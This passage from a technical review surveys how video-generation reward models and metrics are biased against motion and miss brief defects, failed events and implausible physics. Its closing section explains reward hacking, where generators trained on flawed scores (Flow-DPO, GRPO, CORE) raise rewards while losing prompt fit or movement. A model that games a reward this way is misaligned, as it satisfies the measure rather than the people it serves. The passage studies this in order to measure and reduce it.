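| Score based on optical flow | −35% | −88% |
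| Li and colleagues' motion-aware reward model | +1% | +9% |

The 61% fall covers only the UniVideo clips that had genuine movement at the start. Across all the UniVideo clips, the composite reduced movement by 28%. Li and colleagues report that their own reward model preserved more movement than the composite on every clip in the subset, with p = 0.016 in a one-sided sign test. Six wins out of six would give that value, so the subset probably had only six clips. The CogVideoX-2b results come from eight clips. These experiments show that training on a consistency score can remove movement, but only roughly how much.

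The composite rose 19% on CogVideoX-2b, so training on a biased score doesn't always make a model's clips more still. Training favors whichever changes most easily raise the score from the model's starting point, and for CogVideoX-2b these may have been changes in appearance. The study doesn't include human ratings of the trained models' clips, so it's unclear whether the extra movement was an improvement.

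Choosing the highest-scoring clip from several ordinary UniVideo outputs did not reduce movement comparably. Selection can only pick from what the model already makes, and none of the candidates resembled a copy with repeated frames. A developer might therefore use a score safely for selection and notice its bias only after starting to train on it.

### A reward model that receives frame differences

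Li and colleagues built their remedy on a reward model for video edits, which they had trained on about 7,700 edited videos, each rated by about six people. To find out what the model's internal features encode about movement, they trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier distinguished originals from frozen copies with 96.2% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 52.9% when frames were doubled or quadrupled, which is no better than guessing.

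They therefore gave the model a second input, made of the differences between neighbouring frames:

Δ_t = tanh(x_(t+1) − x_t),

where x_t is the frame at time t. The function tanh squeezes every difference into the range from −1 to 1, so that a few very large differences don't dominate. When a frame repeats, Δ_t is zero at every pixel, which makes the repetition easy to detect.

Training then used two kinds of pairs, in which the original had to score higher than either a suppressed copy or a shaken one. In the shaken copy, each frame was separately shifted by up to 6 pixels and rotated by up to 2 degrees at random. A third part of the training, the "anchor", kept the new model's scores for ordinary edits correlated with the earlier model's. The table shows the results of removing one component at a time. Its first two columns cover 30 source videos, edited with a model that the training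 data didn't include.

| Version | Detects doubled frames | Rejects shaking | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without shaken copies | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

The version without shaken copies detected every loss of movement but did no better than chance at telling real movement from shaking. This confirms the worry about rewarding movement, because a generator could have raised its score by jittering the picture.

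On the 120 VE-Bench edits, the complete model never scored a suppressed copy highest, but repeated frames are easy to detect because they leave exact zeros in the new input. The clips slowed fivefold by blending are a better test because every frame is different. The model favoured the original in 95% of those cases, although its training included no such copies. It did less well on the fakes that used another video's motion, agreeing with the raters on 77% of pairs. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.57, about the same as the composite's 0.55.

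Li and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, which left the earlier model unchanged and added a bonus for movement that matches the source video. The share of cases in which a suppressed copy ranked first fell from 51% to 31%. Matching the source's movement is a better target than movement alone, and its correlation with the human ratings was 0.40. But this fix requires a source video, which is available only in editing. A text-to-video generator has just the prompt, which seldom specifies how far anything should move.

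### Clean slow clips against lively flawed ones

Human labels can also be biased against movement. Wu, Kag and colleagues (*DenseDPO*, 2025) trained a text-to-video generator by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses people's choices between clips without a separate reward model. In the usual procedure, the generator makes two clips from the same prompt, starting from independent noise. One may be nearly still but clean, while the other shows the requested action with distorted limbs or flicker. Wu and colleagues observed that annotators often choose the clean, slow clip, and that training on such choices makes the generator produce clips with less motion.

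They inferred the annotators' tendency from the trained generator rather than measuring it directly. On 419 prompts about human action, DPO lowered the generator's dynamic degree from 83.7 to 72.6, while its scores for picture quality and consistency rose. The instructions may have contributed, because they told annotators to consider match with the prompt, visual quality and consistency over time, but not the amount of movement. Visual quality and consistency are both reasons to prefer a slow clip.

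To test whether reward models have the same bias, Wu and colleagues took 10,000 of these generated clips and made a static copy of each by repeating a single frame. VisionReward scored the static copy higher in 68% to 71% of cases, depending on which frame they repeated. VideoReward did so in only 18% to 20%. In what they call a preliminary analysis, they attribute the difference to how the models combine their scores. VideoReward takes a plain average of its quality scores, while VisionReward bases its weights on people's overall choices, in which clips with more object movement were less likely to be chosen.

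VideoReward thus favoured the moving original about 80% of the time here, but only 43% of the time against Li and colleagues' frozen copies. Differences between the clips probably explain much of the gap. Wu and colleagues' prompts describe actions, so a static copy visibly fails the prompt and loses points for text alignment. A frozen clip can still follow an editing instruction such as changing a coat, so it loses less. Older editing models also tend to leave flicker in their output, which freezing removes along with the movement. *IsoVRBench*, whose clips come from a newer generator, likewise found that VideoReward usually scores the original above a copy with held frames. How VideoReward scores still clips therefore depends on the clips tested, and a single test cannot establish it.

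The human results are easier to reconcile because the two studies used different comparisons. Li and colleagues' raters compared a clip with a damaged version of itself, in which repeated frames added stutter and improved nothing. Wu and colleagues' annotators compared two different clips, and the one with less movement often had fewer visible mistakes. The same person can reject a stuttering copy of a dance and still prefer a slow, clean dance to a fast one in which the dancer's arm loses its shape. A reward model trained on the second kind of comparison can learn to favor slow clips, and its training pairs contain no frozen copies to correct that.

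### Matched pairs and labels for every second

Wu and colleagues solve this by comparing clips that move alike. They mix a real video with noise, as in ordinary training, and have the generator remove the noise. When noise makes up 65% to 80% of the mix, enough of the real video remains to determine the layout and main movements, but the details differ each time. Two clips made this way show the same jump or spin, so annotators choose between them based on their flaws.

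Matched pairs alone preserved more movement but improved quality less. The two clips in a pair share large areas that look fine, but DPO pushes the generator away from the whole losing clip, including those areas, so training can undo some of what the generator already does well.

Labeling every second of video reduces this problem. Each second shows the same moment in both clips, so annotators can compare the clips second by second and mark a tie when neither is better. Training ignores the tied seconds. In over 60% of the pairs, each clip was better in at least one second, which a single label for the whole pair would hide. The table shows results on the 419 action prompts. The first two columns after the number of pairs are VBench scores, and the last is VisionReward's score for how well the video matches the prompt.

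| Training | Pairs labelled | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 83.7 | 56.3 | 0.261 |
| Independent pairs, one label each | 30,000 | 72.6 | 61.2 | 0.355 |
| Matched pairs, one label each | 30,000 | 80.0 | 59.8 | 0.347 |
| Matched pairs, a label per second | 10,000 | 84.7 | 61.5 | 0.359 |

Labelling each second of the clips separately preserved movement and matched or slightly beat the usual procedure on other measures, with a third of the pairs and about the same annotation time. These results come from automatic scores, which have the weaknesses already described, but people who compared clips for another 128 prompts also found more movement and otherwise similar quality. Because both clips in a pair move alike, the labels can stop a generator from losing movement, but they can't teach it to add more.

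Matched pairs are also a hard test for reward models, since the winner can't be identified from the generator or the overall motion. On five-second clips, excluding ties, VideoReward chose the annotators' winner in 59.7% of pairs and VisionReward in 62.1%. On one-second segments, both reached about 72%. OpenAI's general model o3 got 53.5% of the five-second pairs right when it judged whole clips, but 70.6% when it judged each second separately and the majority verdict was used. Short segments helped it find deformed hands and faces, though Wu and colleagues note that it still couldn't interpret complex movements such as cartwheels, which take longer than a second.

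### Measures built for motion

Several groups have designed measures specifically for movement. DEVIL, a 2024 benchmark, found that clips with little movement received inflated quality scores. It also grades prompts by how much movement they call for, from almost static to very high. *VMBench* (Ling, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses those grades to check its own prompts and scores five aspects of motion. TRAJAN, from *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos*, scores how natural the paths of tracked points are. *DynaCue* (Chen, 2026) presents a statistical test for groups of clips.

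| Measure | What it computes | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| VMBench, amplitude | Movement of points on the main subject | Correlation of 0.65 with ratings of how much moves |
| VMBench, smoothness | Sudden drops in picture quality between frames | 0.77 with ratings of smoothness |
| VMBench, coherence | Objects that appear or vanish without cause | 0.55 with ratings of coherence |
| TRAJAN | How well a network reconstructs point paths | 0.29 and 0.25 with ratings of motion consistency, on two datasets |
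| DynaCue | Whether two groups of clips differ | Detects 80% to 91% of differences between groups formed from human judgements |

The raters, clips and questions differed, so these figures don't form a ranking. VMBench's correlations, for example, come from three experts who each rated 1,200 clips on the same qualities its scores measure.

The stillness argument also holds for ordinary generated clips in VMBench's data. Similarity between neighbouring frames correlated negatively with the experts' ratings of movement, at −0.46 using DINO features and −0.43 using CLIP features. Plain optical flow correlated with those ratings at +0.48.

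VMBench's amplitude score improves on plain flow by tracking points on the main subject only. With D_t as their average displacement in frame t, and τ as a threshold for noticeable movement in that type of scene, the score is

(1/T) · Σ min(D_t/τ, 1).

If the subject moves at half the threshold for half the clip and above it for the rest, the score is 0.75. Because of the cap at 1, movement beyond the threshold doesn't raise the score further. But the formula in the supplement to *VMBench* doesn't subtract the camera's movement, so a pan past a parked car shifts the points on the car and counts as the car moving.

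VMBench's "commonsense" score may reproduce VideoReward's bias, because Ling and colleagues trained it on 10,000 clips ranked by VideoReward rather than by people. All five VMBench scores together matched the experts on 70.6% of pairs, counting the clip with the higher average rating as the winner. Leaving out the commonsense score reduced accuracy more than leaving out any other.

TRAJAN tracks points through a clip, then uses a network to compress their paths and reconstruct the paths of other points in the same clip. The network learned from 15 million real clips, so it should reconstruct natural movement well and unnatural movement badly. At each of several distance limits, the number of correctly placed points is divided by the sum of correct points, false positives and misses, and the score is the average of the results. If 80 of 100 visible points land within a limit and 20 land outside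 it, each of the 20 counts as both a false positive and a miss, so the result at that limit is 80/(80 + 20 + 20), or 0.67.

Points that never move are presumably easy to reconstruct, so TRAJAN may still favor still clips to some extent. It also gives a high score to a clip in which a beer glass sinks smoothly into a table. It is most useful when there is plenty of movement. On clips with medium or fast camera motion, its correlations with ratings of motion consistency rose to 0.44 and 0.33. When its scores were averaged over many clips, it ranked 11 generators for realism almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.9. It is a poor choice for picking single clips because its clip-level correlations are low.

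The TRAJAN study tells shaking from travel by measuring the total length of each point's path and the radius of the smallest circle that encloses it. A point that jumps back and forth by 5 pixels 100 times has a path of 500 pixels but a radius of only 2.5. Length predicted how fast people thought objects moved, and radius predicted how fast they thought the camera moved.

The study also suggests that motion ratings depend on how researchers ask for them. In EvalCrafter's original ratings, temporal consistency correlated at −0.58 with optical flow, so raters tended to give higher marks to clips that moved less. A score based on warping error, on which still clips do best, correlated at 0.61 with these ratings. It correlated at only 0.28 with the motion consistency ratings in the TRAJAN survey, which raters gave only if they had seen something move.

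Besides the new wording, the new survey had different raters and clips from more generators. The researchers also corrected raters during the survey, for example when raters gave high consistency marks to jittery clips. Nobody asked the same raters about the same clips using both wordings, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown.

DynaCue compares two groups of clips rather than scoring single clips. It combines measures of sudden changes in optical flow, differences between neighbouring frames, the number of freezes and six VBench scores. To judge whether a difference between the groups could be chance, it repeatedly reassigns the clips to the groups at random and counts how often the random groups differ as much as the real ones.

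In one controlled test, Chen took two groups of 20 clips and froze the picture for 160 milliseconds in about three quarters of the clips in one group. DynaCue detected the difference between the groups in 70% of 200 comparisons. No individual VBench or VideoScore score detected it in more than 8.5%, and false alarms alone would produce about 5%.

VideoScore's consistency score distinguished clips that people rated higher for consistency from those they rated lower in 95% of comparisons for the generator Pika. But it showed no difference in any of 200 comparisons between clips that people preferred for their motion and alternatives for the same prompts. VBench's smoothness score showed a difference in 93.5% of these comparisons and DynaCue in 80%, so a simple formula can do better than VideoScore when it measures the relevant property.

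DynaCue shows whether two groups of clips differ, but not which one has better motion. It also divides the changes in each clip's flow by the clip's usual amount of movement, so if even one clip has no measurable movement, the whole comparison gives no result.

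## Visual defects and requested events that do not happen

Many faults that viewers notice occupy only a small part of a clip, such as a hand that has six fingers for a quarter of a second or a glass that slides across a table before anyone touches it. A clip can also be free of such faults but leave out the event that the prompt asked for. Reward models and automatic metrics often miss these failures, partly because they process so little of the clip.

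### How an obvious defect disappears

Suppose a five-second clip has 120 frames, and a hand is malformed in six frames in a row. A judge receives eight evenly spaced frames, including the first and last, with 16 frames between samples. The six malformed frames can start at any of 115 points. At 77 of those points (67%), all six fall between two samples, so the judge receives no image of the malformed hand.

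Even when a sampled frame includes the hand, shrinking the frame can hide it, a problem that VBench's networks also have. *CodingVBench*, which samples frames in this way, limits them to 448 pixels on the longer side. A hand 60 pixels across in a frame 1,280 pixels wide would shrink to 21 pixels across, or about 4 pixels for each finger.

Averaging scores across frames weakens any remaining signal of the defect. If a metric rates normal frames 0.8 and the six bad ones 0.4, the clip averages 0.78 over all its frames. If the metric samples only eight frames, the average is 0.75 when one of them is bad and 0.80 when none is. Slightly better lighting could raise the score enough to offset the defect.

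*SemComp-Bench* (2026) avoids averaging by telling its judge to report a visual artefact even if it appears only in a small area or a few frames. But under this rule, one false alarm can be enough to flag a whole clip. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of clean frames, and its errors are independent, it flags 15% of clean clips when it checks eight frames and 91% when it checks all 120.

Giving a model more frames doesn't reliably help. In *Omni-Judge* (2026), agreement with people on video quality did not rise steadily with the frame rate, possibly because the underlying model was trained on sparsely sampled video. *Time Blindness* (2025) used clips whose content is visible only through changes between frames. People's accuracy fell from 96% at 30 frames per second to 59% at 10 and zero at 1, while four models of the time scored zero at every rate. *KeyFrame-Compass* (2026) found that its judge's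 scores barely changed between 8, 4 and 2 frames per second. This suggests that using fewer frames could save computation without changing the scores much, but a judge that misses brief defects at every rate would also give stable scores.

A judge can also report a fault without lowering the relevant score. *VibeVideoBench* (2026) added faults to finished videos, for example by mirroring the picture or swapping the two halves. The judge's written reports mentioned both changes every time, but most of the checks aimed at them still passed. Compared with clean copies, mirroring changed the result of only 4.5% more of these checks, and swapping the halves changed 14.9% more.

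### Three failures that one score mixes

Local defects, such as deformed bodies or garbled text, can be visible in a single frame, while violations of physics usually show only across several frames. A missing event may leave no visible fault, and a judge can detect it only by comparing the clip with the prompt.

In *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026), people rated 439 generated robot clips for physical plausibility and, separately, for whether the robot completed its task. For 119 of the clips, the prompt gave an object a property that the starting image didn't show, such as tea as thick as molasses. Raters judged 47 of these clips plausible, but 34 of the 47 ignored the stated property, for instance by showing the tea pour like water. Of the 28 clips that did reflect the property, 15 were physically implausible in some other way.

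On those 119 clips, ranking generators by plausibility alone would put MAGI first, with an average of 3.10 out of 4, even though it completed the task least often, in only 6.7% of cases. Its robot often barely moved, so there was little motion that could look implausible.

### Did the requested event happen?

*CodingVBench*, from November 2026, tests whether scores can be used to tell if a requested event took place. It has three clips for each of 120 VBench prompts. An ordinary video generator, MiniMax-H3, made one clip per prompt, and the coding models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 made the other two by writing programs that draw animated scenes. Three people judged whether each of the 360 clips met every visible requirement of its prompt. Majority votes settled 359 clips, of which 318 met every requirement and 41 did not.

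The researchers compared these labels with VBench's recognition modules and with two vision-language judges, each of which received eight frames per clip.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Completed clips rejected | Failed coded clips accepted | Failed pixel-generated clips accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every clip | 88.6% | 0 | 9 of 9 | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| VBench modules | 71.6% | 72 | 6 of 9 | 24 of 32 (75.0%) |
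| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.7% | 6 | 8 of 9 | 12 of 32 (37.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.9% | 0 | 8 of 9 | 14 of 32 (43.8%) |

Accepting every clip would agree with people 88.6% of the time, which makes the judges' high agreement less impressive. Both judges accepted about half of the 41 failed clips. Sonnet accepted more of them than Sol but still agrees with people slightly more often, because it rejected no completed clips and most of the clips were completed. When completed and failed clips are weighted equally, agreement is 75% for Sol, 73% for Sonnet, 52% for VBench and 50% for accepting everything. The judges are much better than VBench's modules, but neither judge can be trusted to filter out failures.

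VBench's modules detect recognisable objects and actions, not whether the requested event happens. For the prompt "baby waking up", the coded clip shows a baby waking and stretching but gets an action score of zero, while MiniMax-H3's clip shows a baby that stays asleep and gets a one. Sol also makes this kind of mistake, accepting MiniMax-H3's clip for "arranging flowers", which people had marked as a failure.

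The researchers chose prompts based on VBench's verdicts, so the 71.6% does not estimate how well VBench does on its usual prompts. For 100 of the 120 prompts, they required that VBench had accepted MiniMax-H3's clip. The selection also affects the comparison between the coding models Astra and Opus 5.5. People judged about 96% of each model's clips complete, but VBench accepted 87.5% of Astra's and only 59.2% of Opus 5.5's, which more often used minimal geometric shapes. The published counts imply that at least 25 prompts are in the set because VBench had rejected Opus 5.5's clip. However, VBench also accepted only 62.6% of clips by Opus 4.8, which played no part in the selection, so drawing style probably does affect its verdicts.

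Agreement in *ProxyGenBench* (2026) was also high overall but lower for some kinds of failure. People agreed with 92.9% of its judge's 3,199 verdicts. They agreed with 98.6% of the failures the judge reported in how something looked, but only 71.4% of those it reported in the timing of events or who did what.

### Removing the event from a clip

A program draws the coded clips, so the researchers could also change one thing at a time. They made 60 pairs of original and edited clips, ten for each of six edits. Five of the edits make the clip no longer match the request, and the sixth only shifts the colours. In the table, an evaluator gets both clips right if it accepts the original and rejects the mismatched version or, when only the colours differ, accepts both.

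| Edit | VBench scores original higher | Sol scores original higher | Both clips right: VBench / Sol / Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor frozen | 10% | 100% | 10% / 90% / 90% |
| Object misses its target | 0% | 100% | 0% / 70% / 40% |
| Camera pans over frozen actor | 10% | 100% | 10% / 90% / 60% |
| Left and right swapped | 0% | 100% | 0% / 100% / 100% |
| Events or camera reversed | 40% | 100% | 0% / 100% / 90% |
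| Colours shifted | – | – | 100% / 90% / 100% |

VBench's perfect result on shifted colours means little, since it also accepted every clip in which the object missed its target. Its failure on swapped sides comes from a simple rule. To decide whether two objects are side by side, it checks whether

|x₂ − x₁| > |y₂ − y₁|,

where x and y are the objects' horizontal and vertical positions. If an aeroplane is at x = 200 and a train at x = 900, the horizontal distance is 700. Mirroring the picture puts the aeroplane on the wrong side of the train but leaves the distance at 700.

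Sol scored all 50 broken clips below their originals, and Sonnet did so for 46. Yet Sol accepted 12 of MiniMax-H3's 32 real failures. Ranking two nearly identical animations is easier than deciding whether a single clip passes. When an object missed its target, Sol always scored the original higher but judged both clips correctly in only seven of the ten pairs. With only ten pairs per edit, even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of 72%.

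The number of sampled frames affected Sol's results on the pairs much more than its overall agreement with people. Sol agreed with people 91.1% of the time with only the middle frame of each clip and 92.7% with eight frames. On the pairs, going from one frame to eight raised its success rate from 20% to 90% for frozen actors and from zero to 100% for reversals. On missed targets, it got 40% right with one or four frames and 70% with eight. Sol also rejected a correct sword fight because it found no contact between the blades, which may have touched between two sampled frames.

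### Attractive clips with the wrong content

The *CodingVBench* annotators separately chose which of two clips looked better in composition, lighting, texture and detail. In 99 pairs they preferred MiniMax-H3's clip to the coded animation, but VBench's aesthetic predictor favoured the coded animation in 81 of them (82%). The researchers conclude that aesthetic rankings often oppose human preference. However, the predictor also favoured the coded animation in 115 of the other 140 pairs (82%), which suggests that its choices were unrelated to the annotators' preferences.

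Appearance is an even worse guide when users want to learn something. In *Knowledge-Intensive Video Generation*, Wang and Chen (2026) gave nine generators short requests, such as how to set up cellular service on a Google Pixel 10. One convincing video shows someone inserting a physical SIM card, although the correct setup uses software. Six annotators, who could consult reference videos and search online, compared 108 pairs of roughly one-minute videos, with one annotator judging each pair. The table shows how often each score favoured the video the annotator found more factual, with half credit for ties.

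| Score | Agreement on factuality |
|---|---|
| Imaging quality (VBench-Long) | 38.9% |
| Motion smoothness (VBench-Long) | 39.8% |
| Background consistency (VBench-Long) | 51.9% |
| Dynamic degree (VBench-Long) | 56.5% |
| Wang and Chen's factual precision | 70.8% |

With 108 pairs, the margin of error is about 9 points, so imaging quality and motion smoothness did slightly worse than guessing, and the next two can't be distinguished from guessing. This is probably due to the mix of generators, because those designed for long videos were the least factual but scored highest on several visual dimensions. A score that rewards a steady picture therefore tended to favour them. These figures don't mean that a sharper video from the same generator is less accurate.

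To compute factual precision, Gemini 3.1 Pro lists the factual claims a video makes, such as where a button is, and checks each against its own knowledge. The score is the share it finds correct. The weak point is listing the claims. A video about depositing a cheque by phone showed two images of the front, but Gemini described them as front and back. It then judged all 11 of its claims correct, so the video scored 100%. In a test on four generators, giving Gemini a still or short clip with each claim during checking lowered agreement from 70.4% to 58.3%. Wang and Chen suspect that the extra visual details distracted the model from the claim.

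### Judging physical plausibility

Automatic judges agree with people less about physics than about whether scripted events occur. *MSBench* (Huang et al.) compared a vision-language judge's scores with average human ratings of the same videos. The rank correlation for scripted events was 0.65 across individual videos and 0.86 across generators. For physical plausibility, it was 0.31 and 0.66. Such a judge is therefore little help in choosing an individual video for its physics. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), which breaks the task into questions, finds that automatic answers match people's closely on objects but less well on actions and physics.

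The wording of the question makes a large difference to how well vision-language models tell plausible clips from implausible ones. Milkey and colleagues first asked ten models whether each of their robot clips was plausible. On the 320 clips without a hidden property, the average AUC (the chance that a plausible clip gets a higher score than an implausible one) was 0.53, and guessing gives 0.5. They then asked about specific errors, such as objects that vanish, float or pass through each other, and told the models to ignore task success and the amount of motion. The average rose to 0.64, and the best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, went from 0.55 to 0.75.

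The models did not become equally good at every part of the task. Qwen3-VL-32B reached only 0.57 at judging whether a clip reflected the property stated in the prompt. Milkey and colleagues also combined all ten models with measurements of motion and got an AUC of 0.71 for plausibility on the 119 clips with hidden properties. Predicting plausibility from the generator alone worked as well, at 0.72, as it did in *IsoVRBench*, but the combined system still scored 0.67 among clips from one generator.

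Judges that accept too many clips make far more errors when most clips are defective. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) had five generators recreate real videos of physical processes from the first frame and a caption. People found at least one glitch in 83.3% of the third-person clips and 93.5% of the first-person ones. Among clips with glitches that untrained viewers readily noticed, Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 74.4% of the third-person clips and 90.1% of the first-person ones. A judge that accepted every clip would agree with people 88.6% of the time in *CodingVBench*, but on only 6.5% of the first-person clips in *Physion-Eval*.

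### Measuring how bodies move

*HumanScore* (2026) measures the body rather than rating general plausibility. Thirteen generators made clips of one person performing each of 51 movements, both gently and intensely. Software then checked for extra limbs and reconstructed the body in three dimensions to check bone lengths, joint angles, collisions between body parts, speed and smoothness.

Five of the six measures combine faults over a clip with the formula

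score = 100 · (1 − 0.5·frequency − 0.3·severity − 0.2·persistence).

Frequency is the share of frames with a fault, and persistence is the longest unbroken run of faulty frames as a share of the clip. Severity runs from 0 to 1 and is averaged over the faulty frames only, so that fault-free frames don't dilute a brief defect. A fault with a severity of 0.8 in six consecutive frames out of 120 lowers the score to 72.5. Averaging severity over the whole clip would deduct only 4 points. But the same fault in a single frame lowers the score to 75.4, so one false detection can lower the score almost as much as a real defect. The researchers try to limit this by filtering out uncertain measurements and allowing some tolerance.

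Real videos averaged 96.2, and the best generator, Seedance 1.0 Pro Fast, averaged 92.6. The individual measures are less reliable. Six generators scored higher than the real videos for keeping bone lengths constant, which more likely reflects errors in reconstructing a body from one camera than more realistic bodies in the generated videos.

The researchers compared HumanScore with about 1,200 responses from specialists in AI and biomechanics, who chose between two clips on one aspect at a time. The generators' win rates by HumanScore and by the specialists' choices had rank correlations close to 1. This is strong agreement at the system level, but the study doesn't report how well the two agree on individual clips, and it didn't systematically repeat pairs to measure how often raters agreed with each other.

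HumanScore ranks generators on posture in nearly the same order as VBench ranks them on imaging quality, aesthetics and subject consistency, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. For speed and smoothness, the correlations are only 0.19 to 0.35, which could be due to chance with 13 generators. VBench's picture-based scores therefore seem to miss jerks and impossible accelerations that leave each frame looking normal.

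### Asking people where the defect is

A rating for a whole clip can't show whether a judge found the flaw that bothered people, so several datasets record where and when flaws occur. Annotators for *BrokenVideos* (2025) outline the faulty area in each frame. In *GeneVA* (2025), crowd workers draw boxes around at most five defects per clip, a limit that favours the defects most viewers would notice. *DAVID-XR1* (2025) includes a category and a written explanation for each defect, along with its place and time. Annotators for *Skyra* (2025) mark the generated clip beside a matching real one, which helps them tell a defect from something unusual but real.

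Such labels expose detectors that reach the right verdict without finding the evidence. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-Insight*, trained a model to tell real videos from generated ones and to list the defects it found. They compared its lists with defects that people had marked, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2·matches / (defects people marked + defects the model reported).

If people mark ten defects, the model reports ten, and two match, F1 is 20%. In one development experiment, training the model to plan its inspection and having it write out the plan raised its accuracy at spotting generated videos from 78.3% to 86.1%, but its F1 for finding the defects people had marked rose only from 18.4% to 18.7%.

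General models also have difficulty locating a fault in time. On clips with swapped frames and similar disturbances, people in *What's the Catch?* (2026) found the right moment 83% to 89% of the time, while no model exceeded 50%. *PhysTrace* (2026) can test numerical scores in the same way. It contains 499 videos of impossible events, each marked with the interval when the violation occurs. A score passes if its lowest point overlaps that interval. A score that is low for the whole clip because the picture is dim would often fail, even if it ranked the clip correctly.

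Specialised detectors may agree more closely with people about where a defect is. For *ArtiFix* (2026), which repairs faulty areas, eleven observers rated how well a small detector located the defects in seven clips. The detector averaged 3.63, compared with 3.94 for areas based on human annotation. The difference was not significant, but seven clips are too few to show that the two are equally good. On ten clips, the detector scored 3.67, higher than the 3.33 for a system about 1,600 times its size.

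## What happens when a generator is trained on the score

A generator trained on a reward model that agrees with people about ordinary clips can still learn to make clips that people dislike. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, calls this problem, known as reward hacking, a fundamental challenge for video reward models. Researchers have proposed many remedies, but most only delay the problem, and several of the studies did not include human judgments of the trained generator's clips.

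### The training objective

Most training methods pursue some version of the same objective. Liu and colleagues write it as maximising

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(p_new ‖ p_orig),

where r(x, y) is the reward for clip x with prompt y, and E is the average over clips from the generator in training. The second term penalises departures from the original generator. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_new / p_orig) over the new generator's clips. It is 0 if both generators make every clip equally often, and it grows as the new one concentrates on clips that the original rarely made. A larger β makes such changes more costly.

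The generator that maximises this objective has a simple form:

p_new(x) ∝ p_orig(x) · e^(r/β).

Each clip's probability is multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward, even if that reward is wrong. Suppose the original generator's clips all have the same reward, except for the 1% with a glossy sheen, which adds 2 to the reward without making the clip better. After training, glossy clips make up 7% of the output with β = 1, 36% with β = 0.5, and 97% with β = 0.25.

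An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal this fault. Only about 2% of random pairs from the original generator contain one glossy clip and one normal clip, so the sheen can lower pair accuracy by at most about 2 points. Training the generator on the score can spread the error from a few unusual clips to nearly all of them.

### How hard each method pushes on the score

Choosing the best of several clips has the weakest effect and leaves the generator unchanged. If a user generates eight clips and keeps the one with the highest reward, the chance of getting a glossy clip is 7.7%.

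Preference optimisation, such as DPO, trains the generator towards the winners and away from the losers in a set of pairs. Developers often label these pairs before training starts. In that case, the reward model never scores the new kinds of clips the generator learns to make, which limits how far the generator can learn to exploit errors in the score. The generator can still exaggerate whatever distinguished the winners.

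In reinforcement learning, the generator keeps making new clips and the reward model keeps scoring them. A common version, GRPO, makes a group of clips for each prompt and computes each clip's "advantage":

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes clips with positive advantages more likely and clips with negative advantages less likely. If 1% of clips are glossy, 15% of 16-clip groups contain at least one. Once 5% are glossy, 56% of groups do, so training reinforces the glossiness more and more often.

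Training a generator directly on the reward model's gradient can put the most pressure on it to raise its score, because training can move it towards glossy clips before it has produced one by chance. Liu and colleagues warn that VideoReward is open to manipulation because developers can calculate its gradient.

This order is approximate, since the learning rate, the number of steps and β also matter. It fits the video-editing experiments described earlier, in which selection barely affected movement but training with gradients sometimes removed much of it.

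### VideoReward as both teacher and examiner

Liu and colleagues adapted DPO to generators that use rectified flow and called the result Flow-DPO. VideoReward labelled the training pairs by the plain average of its scores for visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt. For each pair, the training penalty is

−log sigmoid(−(β/2) · (Δ_winner − Δ_loser)),

where Δ is the new generator's squared prediction error on a noisy version of the clip, minus the original generator's error. The penalty falls as the new generator gets better at predicting the winner relative to the loser. With a small β, this difference has to grow large before the penalty levels off, so the generator moves further from the original.

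Deriving the formula from an earlier method multiplies β by (1 − t)², so β shrinks as the noise level t rises. When t is 0.9, 1% of the original β remains. Liu and colleagues compared this version with a constant β. The table shows how often VideoReward scored each trained generator's clip above the original generator's, on prompts from the VideoGen-Eval set. The last column comes from VBench's own prompts.

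| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Fit to prompt | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83.19 |
| Ordinary training on winners only | 61% | 76% | 46% | 82.31 |
| Flow-DPO, shrinking β | 88% | 91% | 28% | 80.90 |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 91% | 81% | 68% | 83.41 |

With the shrinking β, the generator improved in visual quality and motion but became much worse at following the prompt. VideoReward's scores showed the loss, but averaging them allows large gains in the other two qualities to outweigh it. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues used a related reward model to steer the generator while it removed the noise, and gave fit to the prompt no weight. The win rates were 86% for visual quality, 93% for motion and 27% for fit to the prompt. Flow-DPO with the shrinking β had almost the same win rates, so it behaved as if its reward had also left out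 the prompt.

Although VBench is an imperfect measure, its scores raise further doubt because they don't show the large improvement in quality that a 91% win rate suggests. VBench's quality score, which ignores the prompt, fell from 84.37 to 81.52 with the shrinking β, although VideoReward rated the new clips higher on visual quality in 88% of comparisons. With the constant β, the quality score fell slightly, to 84.19, and the total score rose only because the clips matched their prompts better.

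These win rates are circular because Liu and colleagues used VideoReward both to pick the winning clips for training and to score the trained generator. They did this to compare training methods fairly. If VideoReward overrated glossy clips, however, training on its picks would teach the generator to make more of them, and each one would count as a success. The win rates show which method raises VideoReward's scores most, but not whether people like the clips.

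Liu and colleagues ran a human evaluation on the VideoGen-Eval prompts. Two annotators reviewed each sample, and a third settled disagreements. They report that the evaluation confirmed the constant-β generator's improvement over the original. They didn't include the shrinking-β generator, so the evidence that it got worse comes from VideoReward's prompt score and VBench.

### A frozen reward model and a generator that stops moving

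In the video-editing experiments, a score that directly rewarded similar frames led one model to remove movement. A reward model trained on human preferences can have the same effect. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a small version of the generator Wan 2.1 with a frozen reward model that scores noisy latents, which avoids decoding every clip into frames.

| Training step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
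|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

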